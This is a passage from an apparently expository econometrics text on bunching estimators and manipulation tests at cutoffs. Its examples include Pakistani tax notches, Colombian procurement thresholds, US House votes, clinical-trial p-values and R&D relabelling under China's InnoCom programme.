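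Wage earners bunched much less than the self-employed, but after the correction, most of the difference seems to have come from frictions rather than from wage earners caring less about tax. Wage earners bunched more at the 700,000-rupee notch than at their other notches, but the dominated region there was also emptier, so frictions had held back fewer of them. The estimated response was about 12,000 rupees, only slightly more than the dominated region's width of about 11,000. People would leave that region even if their elasticity were zero, so the estimated elasticity at this notch was close to zero.

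The elasticities for the self-employed are low for a country where tax audits were rare and ineffective. Kleven and Waseem point out that weak enforcement can cause a lot of evasion without making evasion sensitive to the tax rate. They also consider that people who file returns at all may be unusually honest, but doubt that this explains the whole result.

People with filing experience were less likely to report an income in a dominated region, and people who had reported one there before were more likely to do so again. Kleven and Waseem take this as a sign that many people did not know or notice the incentives. If so, an estimate "without frictions" describes a population that has learned the tax schedule, and that learning might take a long time. The observed response was far smaller. The elasticities for the self-employed are close to zero when multiplied by the share of people who moved.

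The 2008 reform let Kleven and Waseem check their counterfactual, which assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the notches, apart from rounding. After the reform, the distribution for wage earners was smooth at every old cutoff except 500,000 rupees, where a small spike remained. Wage earners below 500,000 did not have to file a return if their employer had already reported their pay, and the reform left that exemption in place. The small spike therefore probably reflects their dislike of filing, and the pre-reform estimate at 500,000 slightly overstates the response to tax.

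### Why a single kink does not reveal the elasticity

A kink has no dominated region, so the friction correction cannot be used there. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues also showed that, even if everyone could adjust freely, the same histogram at a kink would be compatible with different elasticities, and choosing between them requires an assumption about the unobserved density.

The kinked version of the invented schedule can illustrate the proof. The marginal rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent at 400,000 rupees, and 1,130 extra people report exactly that income. The elasticity determines how wide a stretch they came from, and each possible width implies a different density inside it:

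| Elasticity e | Width of the stretch (rupees) | People per 100-rupee bin needed to produce the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,130 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2,260 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 4,530 | 25 |

The histogram doesn't show how many people would have been in each bin of this stretch, because all of them now report 400,000. Incomes above the stretch don't reveal the elasticity either. Each person there earns a fixed percentage less than under the flat tax, about 0.6 percent if e is 0.2 and 1.1 percent if e is 0.4, but an economist who prefers the higher elasticity can assume that these people would have earned slightly more under the flat tax. Populations with either elasticity can then produce the same histogram below, at and above the cutoff, so a larger sample would not help to tell them apart.

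The proof shows that estimating the elasticity requires some assumption about the density, such as that it is unlikely to fall from 50 people per bin to an average of 25 in exactly the stretch that the kink hides. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, shows that requiring the density to be fairly smooth is not enough to determine the elasticity. He starts with a flat density around the kink, lowers it along a gentle curve inside the hidden stretch, and shifts everything above to compensate. The resulting population has a higher elasticity but the same distribution of reported incomes as the original. With smooth densities, though, the two elasticities are close together, and they get closer as the kink gets smaller.

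The polynomial estimator relies on the unstated assumption that the curve fitted to the bins outside the window also describes the counts that the bins inside it would have without the notch. A good fit outside the window cannot confirm this.

### Bounds instead of a single number

Bertanha and colleagues replace the curve with a limit on how steeply the density can change, so the spike yields a range of elasticities. The invented example has 50 people per bin on both sides of the hidden stretch. If the count can change by at most 1 percent of 50 from one bin to the next, the elasticity lies between about 0.19 and 0.21. If the count can change by 4 percent, the range is 0.17 to 0.30. At about 4.4 percent the range has no upper limit, because the density can fall to zero inside the stretch, which can then be arbitrarily wide.

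In their 2022 draft, Bertanha and colleagues applied this method to married, self-employed recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit. A conservative limit on the slope gave an elasticity of at least 0.48, while Saez's straight-line assumption gave 0.77. A model that also used personal characteristics gave 0.55. Characteristics help because they explain some of the variation in what people would have earned, so the economist has to assume less. The last two figures are both lower than in the earlier draft from the last section, but they still differ widely.

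Goff, in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, drops the assumption of a common elasticity and seeks the average response among the people who bunch. One of his assumptions is that the density declines through the hidden stretch, which is plausible for many thresholds high in the income distribution. In that case, the stretch held fewer people than the density at its lower edge suggests, so the bunchers must have come from farther away. The flat-density calculation then gives a lower bound on the response, but there is no upper bound.

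To get bounds on both sides, Goff assumes bi-log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the share of people below each income is a concave function of income, and so is the logarithm of the share above it. This limits how abruptly the density can rise or fall. He suggests checking the property in a reference distribution, such as incomes before a reform introduced the kink. A model's reference policy could supply a similar comparison. The check carries over if the two distributions are related nearly linearly, but the economist can observe that relationship only outside the hidden stretch.

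Goff then recovered the data behind the graphs in 27 published bunching papers. About two thirds of the papers showed a reference distribution. His assumption held in most of these. Statistical tests rejected it in a substantial minority, usually by a small margin and mainly where the outcome was not an amount of money. This supports the assumption more strongly for incomes than for other running variables.

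### How much a notch adds

Bertanha and colleagues prove that, at a notch without frictions, the elasticity can be found by assuming only that the density is continuous. Blomquist and Newey had already made the same point about notches. The extra information comes from the hole, which in the invented example ends at about 448,600 rupees if the elasticity is 0.2 and at about 426,400 if it is 0.05. The edge depends on the marginal buncher's preferences, not on how many people would otherwise have been in the hole. An economist could therefore work out the elasticity from the edge without counting the people in the spike.

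The histogram for the self-employed in Pakistan had no measurable hole above the cutoff. The counts there recovered gradually because at least half of the self-employed were still in the dominated regions and elasticities probably differed from person to person. The estimates therefore again relied on the size of the spike, the height of an extrapolated curve and the assumption that the stuck share is constant. A notch still provides more information than a kink, since the dominated region gives a direct measure of frictions. But the proof that a notch identifies the elasticity assumes there are no frictions, and a notch usually moves people from farther away than a kink does, so the curve has to be extrapolated over a wider range.

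### When the heap spreads out

So far we have assumed that everyone who moves lands exactly on the cutoff, but people who aim for it often miss. A shopkeeper can't know in November how much she will earn in December, and an employee may have only two jobs to choose from, neither of which pays exactly the cutoff amount. The heap then spreads over a range of incomes, which economists call diffuse bunching.

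The spikes at the Pakistani income notches were sharp, so Kleven and Waseem could treat frictions as affecting only whether people moved. The response to another Pakistani rule was more spread out. People who earned at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, while those just under half paid the lower rates for wage earners. Many people reported a share of exactly one half even though the higher rates applied there, perhaps because they split their income evenly for convenience or misread the rule. After excluding them, Kleven and Waseem found a heap just below one half, but far more people were missing above the cutoff than had gathered below it. Many had apparently moved to a range of shares well below the cutoff. Counting only the heap would have understated the response, so Kleven and Waseem did not use it to estimate how large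 the response was.

The usual remedy is to widen the window until it contains the whole heap. The curve then has to span a wider gap, and the analyst must decide where the heap ends. When the heap is scattered, the analyst also can't tell who bunched, since someone at 399,000 rupees may have aimed for 400,000 or may have earned 399,000 all along. Goff adapts his bounds to this case by averaging over everyone who intends to bunch. The bounds remain valid but become wider.

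Anagol, Davids and colleagues instead include the frictions in the model. A person who can choose among only a few incomes will take the best one available, which will often be near the kink rather than on it. The shape of the heap therefore depends on both the frictions and the elasticity, and an economist can estimate the two together. A very spread-out heap suggests that people had few options. But the estimate now depends on having the right model of frictions. The Pakistani results suggest this could be difficult, since some people there seem not to have known the tax schedule at all, and a model of limited options describes their problem poorly.

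### When few people bunch

A large dataset does not guarantee a precise estimate, because only the people near the cutoff who responded carry information about the response. Huang works out how the error depends on the number of observations n, the size of the kink d, and the share γ of people who would be at the cutoff for other reasons. For a simple kink without frictions, the smallest possible worst-case error is of the order

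√[(γ + d)/(n·d²)] + d^s,

up to a ceiling. The number s describes how smooth the density is, and it equals 1 when the density has a limited slope. The term with the square root is sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. The term d^s comes from the hidden stretch and stays the same however many returns the economist collects. A larger kink brings in more bunchers but hides more of the density, so beyond some size it makes the worst-case error larger.

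Huang also simulated how often a conventional 95 percent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, contains the true elasticity. The interval contained it in about 94 percent of the tabulated runs with around 25 expected bunchers, 85 to 87 percent with two, and only 17 to 19 percent with 0.2. These figures were similar for samples of 1,000 and 20,000.

The interval fails because the estimated elasticity and its estimated standard error are both zero when nobody happens to bunch. The interval is then a single point at zero, as if it were certain that people do not respond. If the expected number of bunchers is two, the chance of seeing none is about 13.5 percent, which accounts for nearly all the cases where the interval misses the true elasticity.

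Huang's own intervals contained the true value at least 99.5 percent of the time in these simulations. But with two or fewer expected bunchers, they were nearly useless because they covered almost the whole range of elasticities he allowed. A tall spike does not necessarily help. In one simulation, about 502 of 5,000 observations were at the cutoff, but only two of them, on average, had responded to it. The paper is a new preprint by a single author, who discloses that he used an AI system to help construct and check the proofs. The explanation for the failing intervals, at least, is easy to confirm by hand.

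### A cutoff that moves

It is easier to show that a cutoff caused a spike if the cutoff changes while everything else stays the same. Colombian procurement thresholds change every January because the law sets them in multiples of the monthly minimum wage, which the government resets each year. The multiple depends on which of five budget bands the public body falls in. For a body in the lowest band, the small-purchase threshold was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025. This change helps rule out rounding as the cause of the spike. Rounding is a plausible cause because 28 percent of the estimated values were exact multiples of a million pesos, but a spike caused only by rounding would stay in the same place when the threshold changed.

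Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the bunching moved with the threshold. At the correct threshold, the excess mass was 30.8 times the average counterfactual bin, with each bin 1 percent of the threshold wide. The same estimator gave −1.3 at the previous year's threshold and −1.1 at the next year's, meaning slightly fewer purchases than the curve predicted. They also tested each group of public bodies at the other four groups' thresholds. The average was 32.4 at a group's own threshold and −0.9 at the others.

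The bands also provide a counterfactual that doesn't rely on a polynomial alone. Bodies with larger budgets have higher thresholds, so they have no reason to stay just below a smaller body's threshold, but they also budget in pesos and favor round numbers just as much. Using these bodies as a comparison group for the two lowest bands gave an excess of 41,165 purchases, against 34,223 from the polynomial for the same bands. The two methods give estimates of similar size, but they differ by about a fifth, more than the standard error of 1,614 on the higher figure would suggest.

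Purchases exempt from a threshold should show no bunching there. Colombian law requires the same kind of contest for consulting contracts above and below the higher, open-tender threshold, and their estimated excess at that threshold was −15, with a standard error of 17. Some other exempt procedures had a small spike, mostly at the exact value of the threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño think officials use the threshold as a convenient budgeting figure even where it has no legal force, and estimate that this accounts for roughly a tenth of the bunching they measured.

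These checks leave little doubt that the small-purchase threshold caused most of the spike, but they don't show that the formula in step 6 would give a sensible estimate of the response. Applied mechanically, it would give an average reduction in purchase value of about 31 percent of the threshold. If officials had reduced their purchases this way, the deficit above the threshold would be as large as the excess below it. But with the comparison-group counterfactual, the deficit up to one and a half times the threshold was only 31 percent of the excess, compared with 80 percent at the tender threshold.

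So most of the extra small purchases were probably not somewhat larger purchases that officials had reduced. Some officials may have split a big purchase into several small ones. Purchases just below the threshold were more likely than other small purchases to have a similar purchase from the same supplier within 45 days, but the difference was only 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0 percent, too little to explain the gap. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that officials may also have used the quick procedure for things they would otherwise have bought another way, such as by direct contracting. Those purchases need not have changed in value, but dividing the spike by the density would still count them as a response in value.

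## Testing for a break in the density at a cutoff

The estimators in the last section extend a curve across a wide window to measure how far people moved. Testing whether the density breaks at the cutoff requires only the observations close to it. These tests come from regression-discontinuity studies, where bunching beside the cutoff is a problem rather than the object of study.

### Why sorting spoils a comparison

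A regression-discontinuity study estimates the effect of something that people receive only if their running variable reaches a cutoff. Suppose a university gives scholarships to applicants who score at least 60 on an entrance exam. Applicants with 59.9 and 60.1 should be similar in ability and family income, so if those with 60.1 are more likely to graduate, the scholarship is probably the reason. This reasoning is valid only if nothing else about the applicants changes abruptly at 60.

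That can fail when people know the rule. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to waiting rooms A and B, planning to give those in A a drug and those in B a placebo. If some patients learn of the plan and move to A, the groups are no longer comparable. But the doctor might notice because room A would be crowded. McCrary tests for the same crowding beside a cutoff.

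Applicants who study hard raise their marks, but luck still decides whether they get 59.9 or 60.1, so studying alone does not cause a break in the density at 60. McCrary builds on a result by the economist David Lee. If the density of scores is continuous for every type of applicant, each type is as likely to land just above the cutoff as just below it. Both groups then contain the same mix of people, and the overall density is continuous too. A break suggests that some applicants, or the people marking them, could control scores more precisely.

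McCrary simulated 50,000 workers and a training programme open only to those with low earnings. Some workers near the earnings limit, those with the most to gain from the training, cut their hours to qualify. The average benefit of training therefore jumped at the limit, which would have misled a study comparing people on either side of it. A researcher could not have observed that jump directly, but could have seen the clear break in the density of earnings at the limit.

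### McCrary's test

The test compares the density just above the cutoff, f₊, with the density just below it, f₋. It starts with a very fine histogram in which no bin straddles the cutoff. McCrary suggests a bin width of 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the running variable and n is the number of observations.

The next step is to fit a separate straight line to the bin heights on each side of the cutoff. In each fit, a bin at distance d from the cutoff gets a weight of 1 − d/h if d is less than the bandwidth h, and zero otherwise. Each line's height at the cutoff is the density estimate for that side. A plain average of nearby bins would be biased if the density slopes there, because all the bins being averaged lie on one side of the cutoff.

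The log jump is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

and its approximate standard error is

√[ (24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh) ].

If the estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero, the test rejects continuity at the 5 percent level.

Suppose 10,000 applicants sit the entrance exam, with 240 per mark just above 60 and 200 per mark just below. The jump in log density is ln(240/200), or 0.18. With a bandwidth of 8 marks, the standard error is 0.074, so the jump is significant. With 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.23, too large for the same jump to be significant.

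The bandwidth affects the result much more than the bin width, which hardly matters as long as the bandwidth is more than about ten times larger. A wide bandwidth uses more data, but a straight line may then fit a curved density poorly. McCrary offers an automatic rule based on how sharply the histogram curves, and suggests halving a standard bandwidth to reduce bias. In simulated samples of 1,000 with no break, halving it reduced the average error in the log jump from −0.042 to −0.006 but increased the spread of the estimates from 0.18 to 0.26. The test wrongly indicated a break in 6 percent of samples with the full bandwidth and 4 percent with half of it.

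McCrary applied the test to two kinds of vote in the US House of Representatives. In popular elections, voters can hardly coordinate to produce a particular margin, so he expected no break between narrow losses and narrow wins. Among 16,917 contested elections with a Democratic candidate between 1900 and 1990, the log jump at a margin of zero was −0.060 (standard error 0.108). In roll-call votes, members can bargain and then check how their colleagues voted. Among 35,052 roll calls between 1857 and 2004, the log jump at 50 percent in favour was 0.521 (standard error 0.079), so the density was about 68 percent higher just above one half than just below. In the unsmoothed histogram, bills that passed by one or two votes were 2.6 times as common as bills that failed by one or two.

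Some of this break may have arisen without anyone changing a vote. McCrary notes that the bills most likely to reach the floor are those that leaders expect to pass narrowly, so many bills heading for a narrow defeat may never appear in the data. The test cannot distinguish this selection from bargaining over votes.

McCrary chose the bandwidths for elections and roll calls by eye because the automatic ones seemed to smooth away detail near the cutoff. He used less than a sixth of the automatic bandwidth for elections and about a quarter for roll calls. A researcher with this much freedom could often influence a borderline result, though the roll-call break, at 6.6 standard errors, is not borderline.

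### Estimating the density without bins

*Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) describes a test that doesn't need a histogram. The test uses the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. It climbs faster where observations are denser, so its slope is the density. In the exam example, it climbs by 2 percentage points per mark just below 60 and by 2.4 points per mark just above.

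The test fits a polynomial to this function on each side of the cutoff and compares the two slopes there. A polynomial only approximates the true curve, so the method estimates the bias with a higher-order polynomial, subtracts it, and adjusts the standard error for the correction. The software chooses the bandwidth by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error, and can use a different bandwidth on each side.

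A restricted version of the test assumes that the density jumps at the cutoff but has the same slope and curvature on both sides. With a quadratic, it estimates four numbers instead of six, which makes a real break easier to detect if the assumption holds.

The older and newer tests often disagree. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran both on 45 datasets from 36 published studies in political science. McCrary's test found a significant break in 38 percent of the datasets, and the newer test in 16 or 11 percent, depending on the polynomial's order. Nobody knows which of these datasets contain real sorting, so the comparison doesn't show which test is more accurate. The newer test also sometimes estimated a negative density, which is impossible.

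### Sorting without a break, and breaks without precise control

A density can be continuous even though people have sorted around the cutoff. McCrary gives the example of a summer school for pupils who fail a test. It helps half of them and harms the other half, with an average effect of zero. Teachers can tell which pupils it would help. They lower the marks of some who narrowly passed and would benefit, and raise the marks of an equal number who narrowly failed and would be harmed. The density stays continuous because the changes cancel out, but a study would wrongly conclude that summer school helps pupils on average.

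Scores can also change in ways unrelated to the cutoff's exact position. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2016), in *Bounds on Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, consider a welfare programme for households whose poverty score reaches a cutoff. If households misreport what they own but don't know the formula, many scores will be wrong, but no household can ensure that its score reaches the cutoff. The density and the mix of households both remain continuous, so a comparison at the cutoff is still valid even though the scores exaggerate poverty. A density test therefore doesn't check whether scores are honest or accurate.

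A break does not always invalidate a study. If teachers give bonus points to randomly chosen pupils who narrowly failed, more pupils will end up just above the pass mark than just below it, but the two groups will still be comparable.

Nor does a break require anyone to control a score precisely. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, distinguish precise control of the final score from a precise decision about whether to change it. In their simplest model, a teacher gains β from passing a pupil and pays a cost κ for each mark added. The teacher raises a failing pupil to exactly the pass mark c if the original mark R* satisfies

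β ≥ κ(c − R*),

and leaves every other mark alone. This produces a heap at the pass mark and a shortage just below it. If the teacher could add marks only imprecisely, the heap would spread out, but the shortage would remain because the teacher still changes only failing marks.

Resits have a similar effect. Suppose half of all candidates fail an exam, everyone who fails retakes it once, and the examiners record only the latest mark. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a candidate's second mark is unrelated to the first. Compared with the first attempt, the density of recorded marks is then half as high just below the pass mark, where only resit marks remain, and one and a half times as high just above it, where resit marks are added to first-time passes. The density therefore triples at the pass mark, even though no candidate could aim at a particular mark.

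McCrary suggested that the test is informative when everyone who changes their score moves it in the same direction. Ishihara and Sawada prove that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a continuous density to guarantee a valid comparison. They instead require all precise manipulation, whether by control or by decision, to favour the same side of the cutoff. The density is then continuous if and only if there is no harmful manipulation.

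### When the test finds nothing

Researchers who run a density test usually hope to find no break, and they often treat a non-significant result as evidence that nobody sorted. Fitzgerald objects that a small sample can also hide a real break. With 1,000 applicants in the exam example, McCrary's test would detect the 20 percent jump only about one time in eight. A researcher could make a break less significant by discarding data.

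An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides on the largest break that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the data rule out anything larger. Fitzgerald's version uses McCrary's log jump. If ε is the largest acceptable ratio between the two densities, the interval

θ ± 1.645 standard errors

must lie entirely between −ln ε and ln ε. Logarithms make the limits symmetric, so that an upward jump of 50 percent counts the same as a downward jump of a third.

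An equivalence test and an ordinary test can lead to different conclusions from the same data, as in the exam example. With 10,000 applicants, the interval for the jump runs from 6 to 36 percent, so the break is statistically significant, but the interval excludes a jump of 50 percent. With 1,000 applicants, the break is not significant, but the density could be as much as 77 percent higher above the cutoff. In McCrary's data on House elections, the interval runs from 21 percent lower to 12 percent higher, so the break is not significant and the interval excludes a jump of 50 percent.

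Fitzgerald could not rule out an upward jump of 50 percent or more for 44 percent of the 45 breaks. This failure rate rose to as much as 83 percent when he used the newer density estimator or averaged within each publication first. With McCrary's estimator, the rate falls below 5 percent only if a researcher treats a jump of 350 percent as negligible. About three quarters of the running variables were vote shares, so these results mostly concern close elections.

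Fitzgerald concludes that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in such research. The failure rate does not support so strong a conclusion, because a dataset may fail an equivalence test only because it is too small. Half of the datasets had 1,450 observations or fewer, and the smallest had 134. He also reports an average break equivalent to a 26 percent upward jump, but some of the estimated jumps are downward, and the simple average of the log jumps corresponds to only about 8 percent. The study does show that many published density tests provide little reassurance.

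### Whole-number scores and several cutoffs at once

These tests assume that the running variable is continuous, so a large enough sample will contain observations arbitrarily close to the cutoff. If an exam gives only whole marks, the closest mark below 60 is always 59. Even without sorting, more people may get 60 than 59 because the distribution slopes upward there. The problem is worse on a scale from 1 to 10, where a smooth distribution could have twice as many 7s as 6s.

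Cattaneo and colleagues say their method can handle discrete scores under additional assumptions, and also mention a test Frandsen designed for such scores in 2017. Frandsen's test compares the number of observations at the cutoff with the numbers at the values on either side. If the three counts would lie on a straight line without sorting, the middle one should be about a third of the total. Suppose the cutoff is 60, and 200 people get 59, 290 get 60 and 220 get 61. The count at 60 is more than four standard deviations above a third of the total, which is about 237. The analyst must decide how much curvature to allow before treating such a result as suspicious, and on a coarse scale that decision may determine the outcome.

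This approach works best when people pile up on the cutoff value itself. If the counts were 200, 240 and 240, the middle count would be only about one standard deviation above a third of the total, even though the density rose by 20 percent at the cutoff. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) also treats its running variable as discrete, but it estimates how many people manipulated their result at each value, not just at the cutoff.

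Some rules use several running variables, such as a scholarship that requires a minimum mark in both mathematics and reading. The cutoff is then a boundary in the two-dimensional space of marks. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) proposes a test of whether the joint density of the running variables is continuous at every point along a boundary of any shape.

### From the jump to a share

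If all the sorting favours one side, the size of the break reveals how many of the people just past the cutoff have no counterparts on the other side. Gerard and colleagues call these people always-assigned. Everyone else near the cutoff could have landed on either side, so their density is the same above and below it. Since the always-assigned are all above, their share of the people there is

τ = 1 − f₋/f₊.

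If θ is the log jump, this is 1 − e^(−θ). In the exam example it is 1 − 200/240, or one sixth. For McCrary's roll calls it would be about 41 percent.

The researcher can't tell which individuals are always-assigned, but can use their share to put bounds on the effect of a scholarship. Suppose 70 percent of the applicants just above 60 graduate, and 60 percent of those just below do. Of every 240 applicants above, 168 graduate and 40 are always-assigned. If all 40 graduate, so do 128 of the remaining 200, or 64 percent. If none of the 40 graduate, 168 of the remaining 200 do, or 84 percent. For applicants who could have landed on either side, the scholarship therefore raises the graduation rate by between 4 and 24 percentage points. This range accounts for sorting but not for sampling error, which requires a confidence interval around the bounds.

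The formula assumes that nobody sorts in the other direction. That assumption would fail, for instance, if local officials raised the poverty scores of their supporters and lowered those of their opponents. The formula also assumes that the always-assigned don't pile up at exactly the cutoff value. Gerard and colleagues point out that if they did, the researcher could identify them and leave them out.

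The always-assigned can be people whose scores never changed. In the resit example, they are the candidates who passed the first time, and they make up two thirds of those just above the pass mark (τ = 2/3). The other third passed on a resit. The first-time passers have no counterparts below the pass mark because anyone who fell just short had to sit the exam again. Gerard and colleagues call such cases "manipulated" too, although nobody has broken a rule.

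### Clinical trials and the 5 percent threshold

A drug company has a strong financial interest in a statistically significant result, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They compared phase II trials, which test a drug on relatively few patients, with phase III trials, which are larger and carry the most weight in regulators' approval decisions. If companies distort results to win approval, the signs should be clearer in phase III.

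Adda and colleagues converted each p-value into a z-score,

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values become larger z-scores. The density of p-values curves sharply near 0.05, whereas the density of z-scores is close to a straight line near 1.96, which makes a break easier to detect.

Adda and colleagues excluded Colgate-Palmolive, which had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. They think the company meant "0.05 or lower". If they had kept these results, one sponsor's reporting mistake would have produced a large spike at exactly z = 1.96.

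They then applied the test by Cattaneo and colleagues to the trials' primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a drug worked. The next table gives the p-values, where a low value indicates a break in the density at 1.96.

| Sponsor | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Smaller companies | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| All companies | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Non-industry sponsors | 0.23 | 0.35 |

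Only the smaller companies' phase III trials had a significant break. The estimated density for the ten largest companies also rose at 1.96, but by an amount that could easily be due to chance. None of these groups had a significant break in phase II.

The evidence for the one significant break is moderate. The table contains six separate samples, excluding the row that combines all companies. If none of them had a real break, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.032 would still be about 18 percent. The finding held up under most of 56 other ways of dividing companies into large and small, with p-values never above 0.146, but these divisions reuse much of the same data. Adda and colleagues also note that secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, had no noteworthy break, but the contrast is not sharp because the p-value for secondary outcomes was 0.06 among smaller companies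 in phase III.

A break at 1.96 could come from companies nudging results just over the threshold or from companies not reporting results that fell short. Nudging would create a surplus just above 1.96, after which the density would fall again. Withholding failures would lower the density below 1.96 and leave the results above it unchanged. To distinguish the two, Adda and colleagues repeated the test at 2.01, where a narrow spike should already have ended, and at 2.46, where a more scattered surplus should have faded.

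| Change in density at | z = 1.96 | z = 2.01 | z = 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | +0.029 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
| Smaller companies | +0.166 | +0.056 | +0.177 |

The density showed no sign of falling at either point. Adda and colleagues conclude that the density of the smaller companies' results shifts upward at the threshold and stays high, which suggests that some companies withheld unfavourable results. They contrast this with academic journals, where other researchers have found spikes just above 1.96, perhaps partly because editors prefer significant findings.

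The result at 2.46 also casts some doubt on this explanation. The increase there was significant and slightly larger than the one at 1.96, but 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, which has no special importance, so withheld failures would not cause a jump there. Rounding might, since a p-value reported as 0.01 becomes a z-score of 2.58 and would add to the density just above 2.46. If the density is uneven for reasons like this, the break at 1.96 is weaker evidence of a response to the threshold.

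Phase III trials also had a much higher share of significant results overall. The share rose from 46.0 percent in phase II to 67.9 percent in phase III for the ten largest companies, and from 49.9 to 75.7 percent for smaller companies. This could happen without any distortion, because companies tend to drop a drug after a disappointing phase II trial. Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation, and note that it saves money and spares patients from trials of drugs that are unlikely to work.

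To measure the effect of selective continuation, the researchers read the protocols of the phase II trials and looked for later phase III trials of the same drugs for the same conditions. They found a match for a third of the phase II trials run by companies. They then estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II z-score and other features of the trial, and weighted each phase II result by that chance. The reweighted results show what phase III results would look like if selective continuation were the only difference between the phases.

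For the ten largest companies, this predicted that 64.5 percent of phase III results would be significant, which accounts for about 85 percent of the increase. The remaining gap of 3.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. Smaller companies were less selective about which drugs they continued, so the predicted share was 57.3 percent. That accounts for 29 percent of their increase and leaves 18.4 percentage points unexplained.

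Selective continuation explains the higher share of significant results much better than it explains the break. In the model, the chance of continuing rises smoothly with the phase II z-score, and reweighting a smooth density by a smooth function cannot create a jump at 1.96.

The unexplained 18.4 points may not be due to withheld results either. The prediction assumes that a drug's expected z-score is the same in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. But if the drug works equally well in both, its z-score grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so a trial four times as large would have about twice the z-score. Phase III trials are typically larger, so they could produce more significant results than the model predicts even with honest reporting. On the other hand, some drugs continue because of a lucky phase II result, and their z-scores should tend to fall in phase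 III. The size of the unexplained share depends on the balance between these two effects, which the reweighting does not measure.

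## Genuine change and relabelling at a cutoff

A firm that must spend 3 percent of its sales on research and development (R&D) to get a tax cut can hire more researchers. It can also book some of its managers' salaries as R&D, or persuade an official to alter its reported figure. Any of these would add one firm to the spike at 3 percent, so a histogram of reported R&D can't show which one happened.

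Hiring researchers is an improvement, because it changes what the rule tries to measure. Booking salaries as R&D is relabelling, because the firm reports the same activity under a more favourable heading. Altering the figure is adjusted measurement when the official does it, because the change is made by whoever measures. The next table shows an invented firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan that needs to report 30 million yuan of R&D.

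| Million yuan | Before | Improvement | Relabelling | Adjusted measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported R&D | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other administrative expenses | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Actual R&D | 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 |

Outsiders cannot observe the last row, but they may be able to observe the firm's other expenses. Those expenses fall if the firm relabels and otherwise need not change.

### Research spending in Chinese firms

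*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses other expenses in this way to study InnoCom, a Chinese tax programme. From 2008, the programme offered a corporate tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25 to firms whose R&D spending reached a set share of their sales. The threshold was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones. Firms also had to pass a special audit and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

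In 2011, firms of each size bunched at their own threshold and not at the other two. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates and did not bunch. They began to bunch at 3 percent after the government withdrew those rates. Chen and colleagues estimated that in 2011 the programme raised average reported R&D by 24.5 percent among large firms within reach of the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

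Chinese accounting rules class R&D as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel. A firm can easily move costs between these items, and an auditor may struggle to notice. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted R&D from administrative expenses and compared the remainder, as a share of sales, across firms reporting different levels of R&D. The remainder dropped abruptly at the R&D threshold for each size of firm, by 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, 1.3 percent for medium-sized firms and 1.4 percent for small ones. The drop for large firms equals about a quarter of the R&D they need to qualify. Firms showed no drop at the thresholds for other sizes.

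Firms could also have raised their R&D share by understating their sales, but average sales showed no break at the thresholds. Firms also did not bunch just above the sales levels that would have moved them into a size group with a lower threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the tax authority has invoices from a firm's trading partners, and because managers want to report high sales, since others judge their performance by them.

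The drop in other expenses compares different firms, and those that join the programme may differ from those that don't. To account for this, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses how much R&D to do and how much to relabel. If δ is the relabelled share of reported R&D, the expected penalty per yuan reported is

(e^(ηδ) − 1) / η.

They estimate η at about 6.8. At that value, relabelling one more percentage point costs over five times as much for a firm that already relabels a quarter of its R&D as for a firm that relabels none. They chose the model's parameters so that simulated large firms matched the real ones in the spread of R&D, the drop in other expenses and the productivity of firms on each side of the threshold.

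In the fitted model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The share ranges from 4.3 percent for the firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and it is highest for firms that find it hardest to expand real research. Firms that moved to the threshold also increased their real R&D, by a median of 16.4 percent. Even firms that relabelled had reason to do so, because the lower tax rate let them keep more of the profit from better technology and each yuan of real research reduced the amount they had to disguise.

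Relabelling makes up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. For example, a large firm might report R&D of exactly 3 percent of sales, of which 24.2 percent is relabelled, after raising its real R&D by 16.4 percent. Its real R&D has then risen from 1.95 to 2.27 percent of sales, which accounts for only 0.32 of the 1.05 percentage point increase in its reported R&D. The other 0.73 points, about 70 percent of the increase, are relabelling. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

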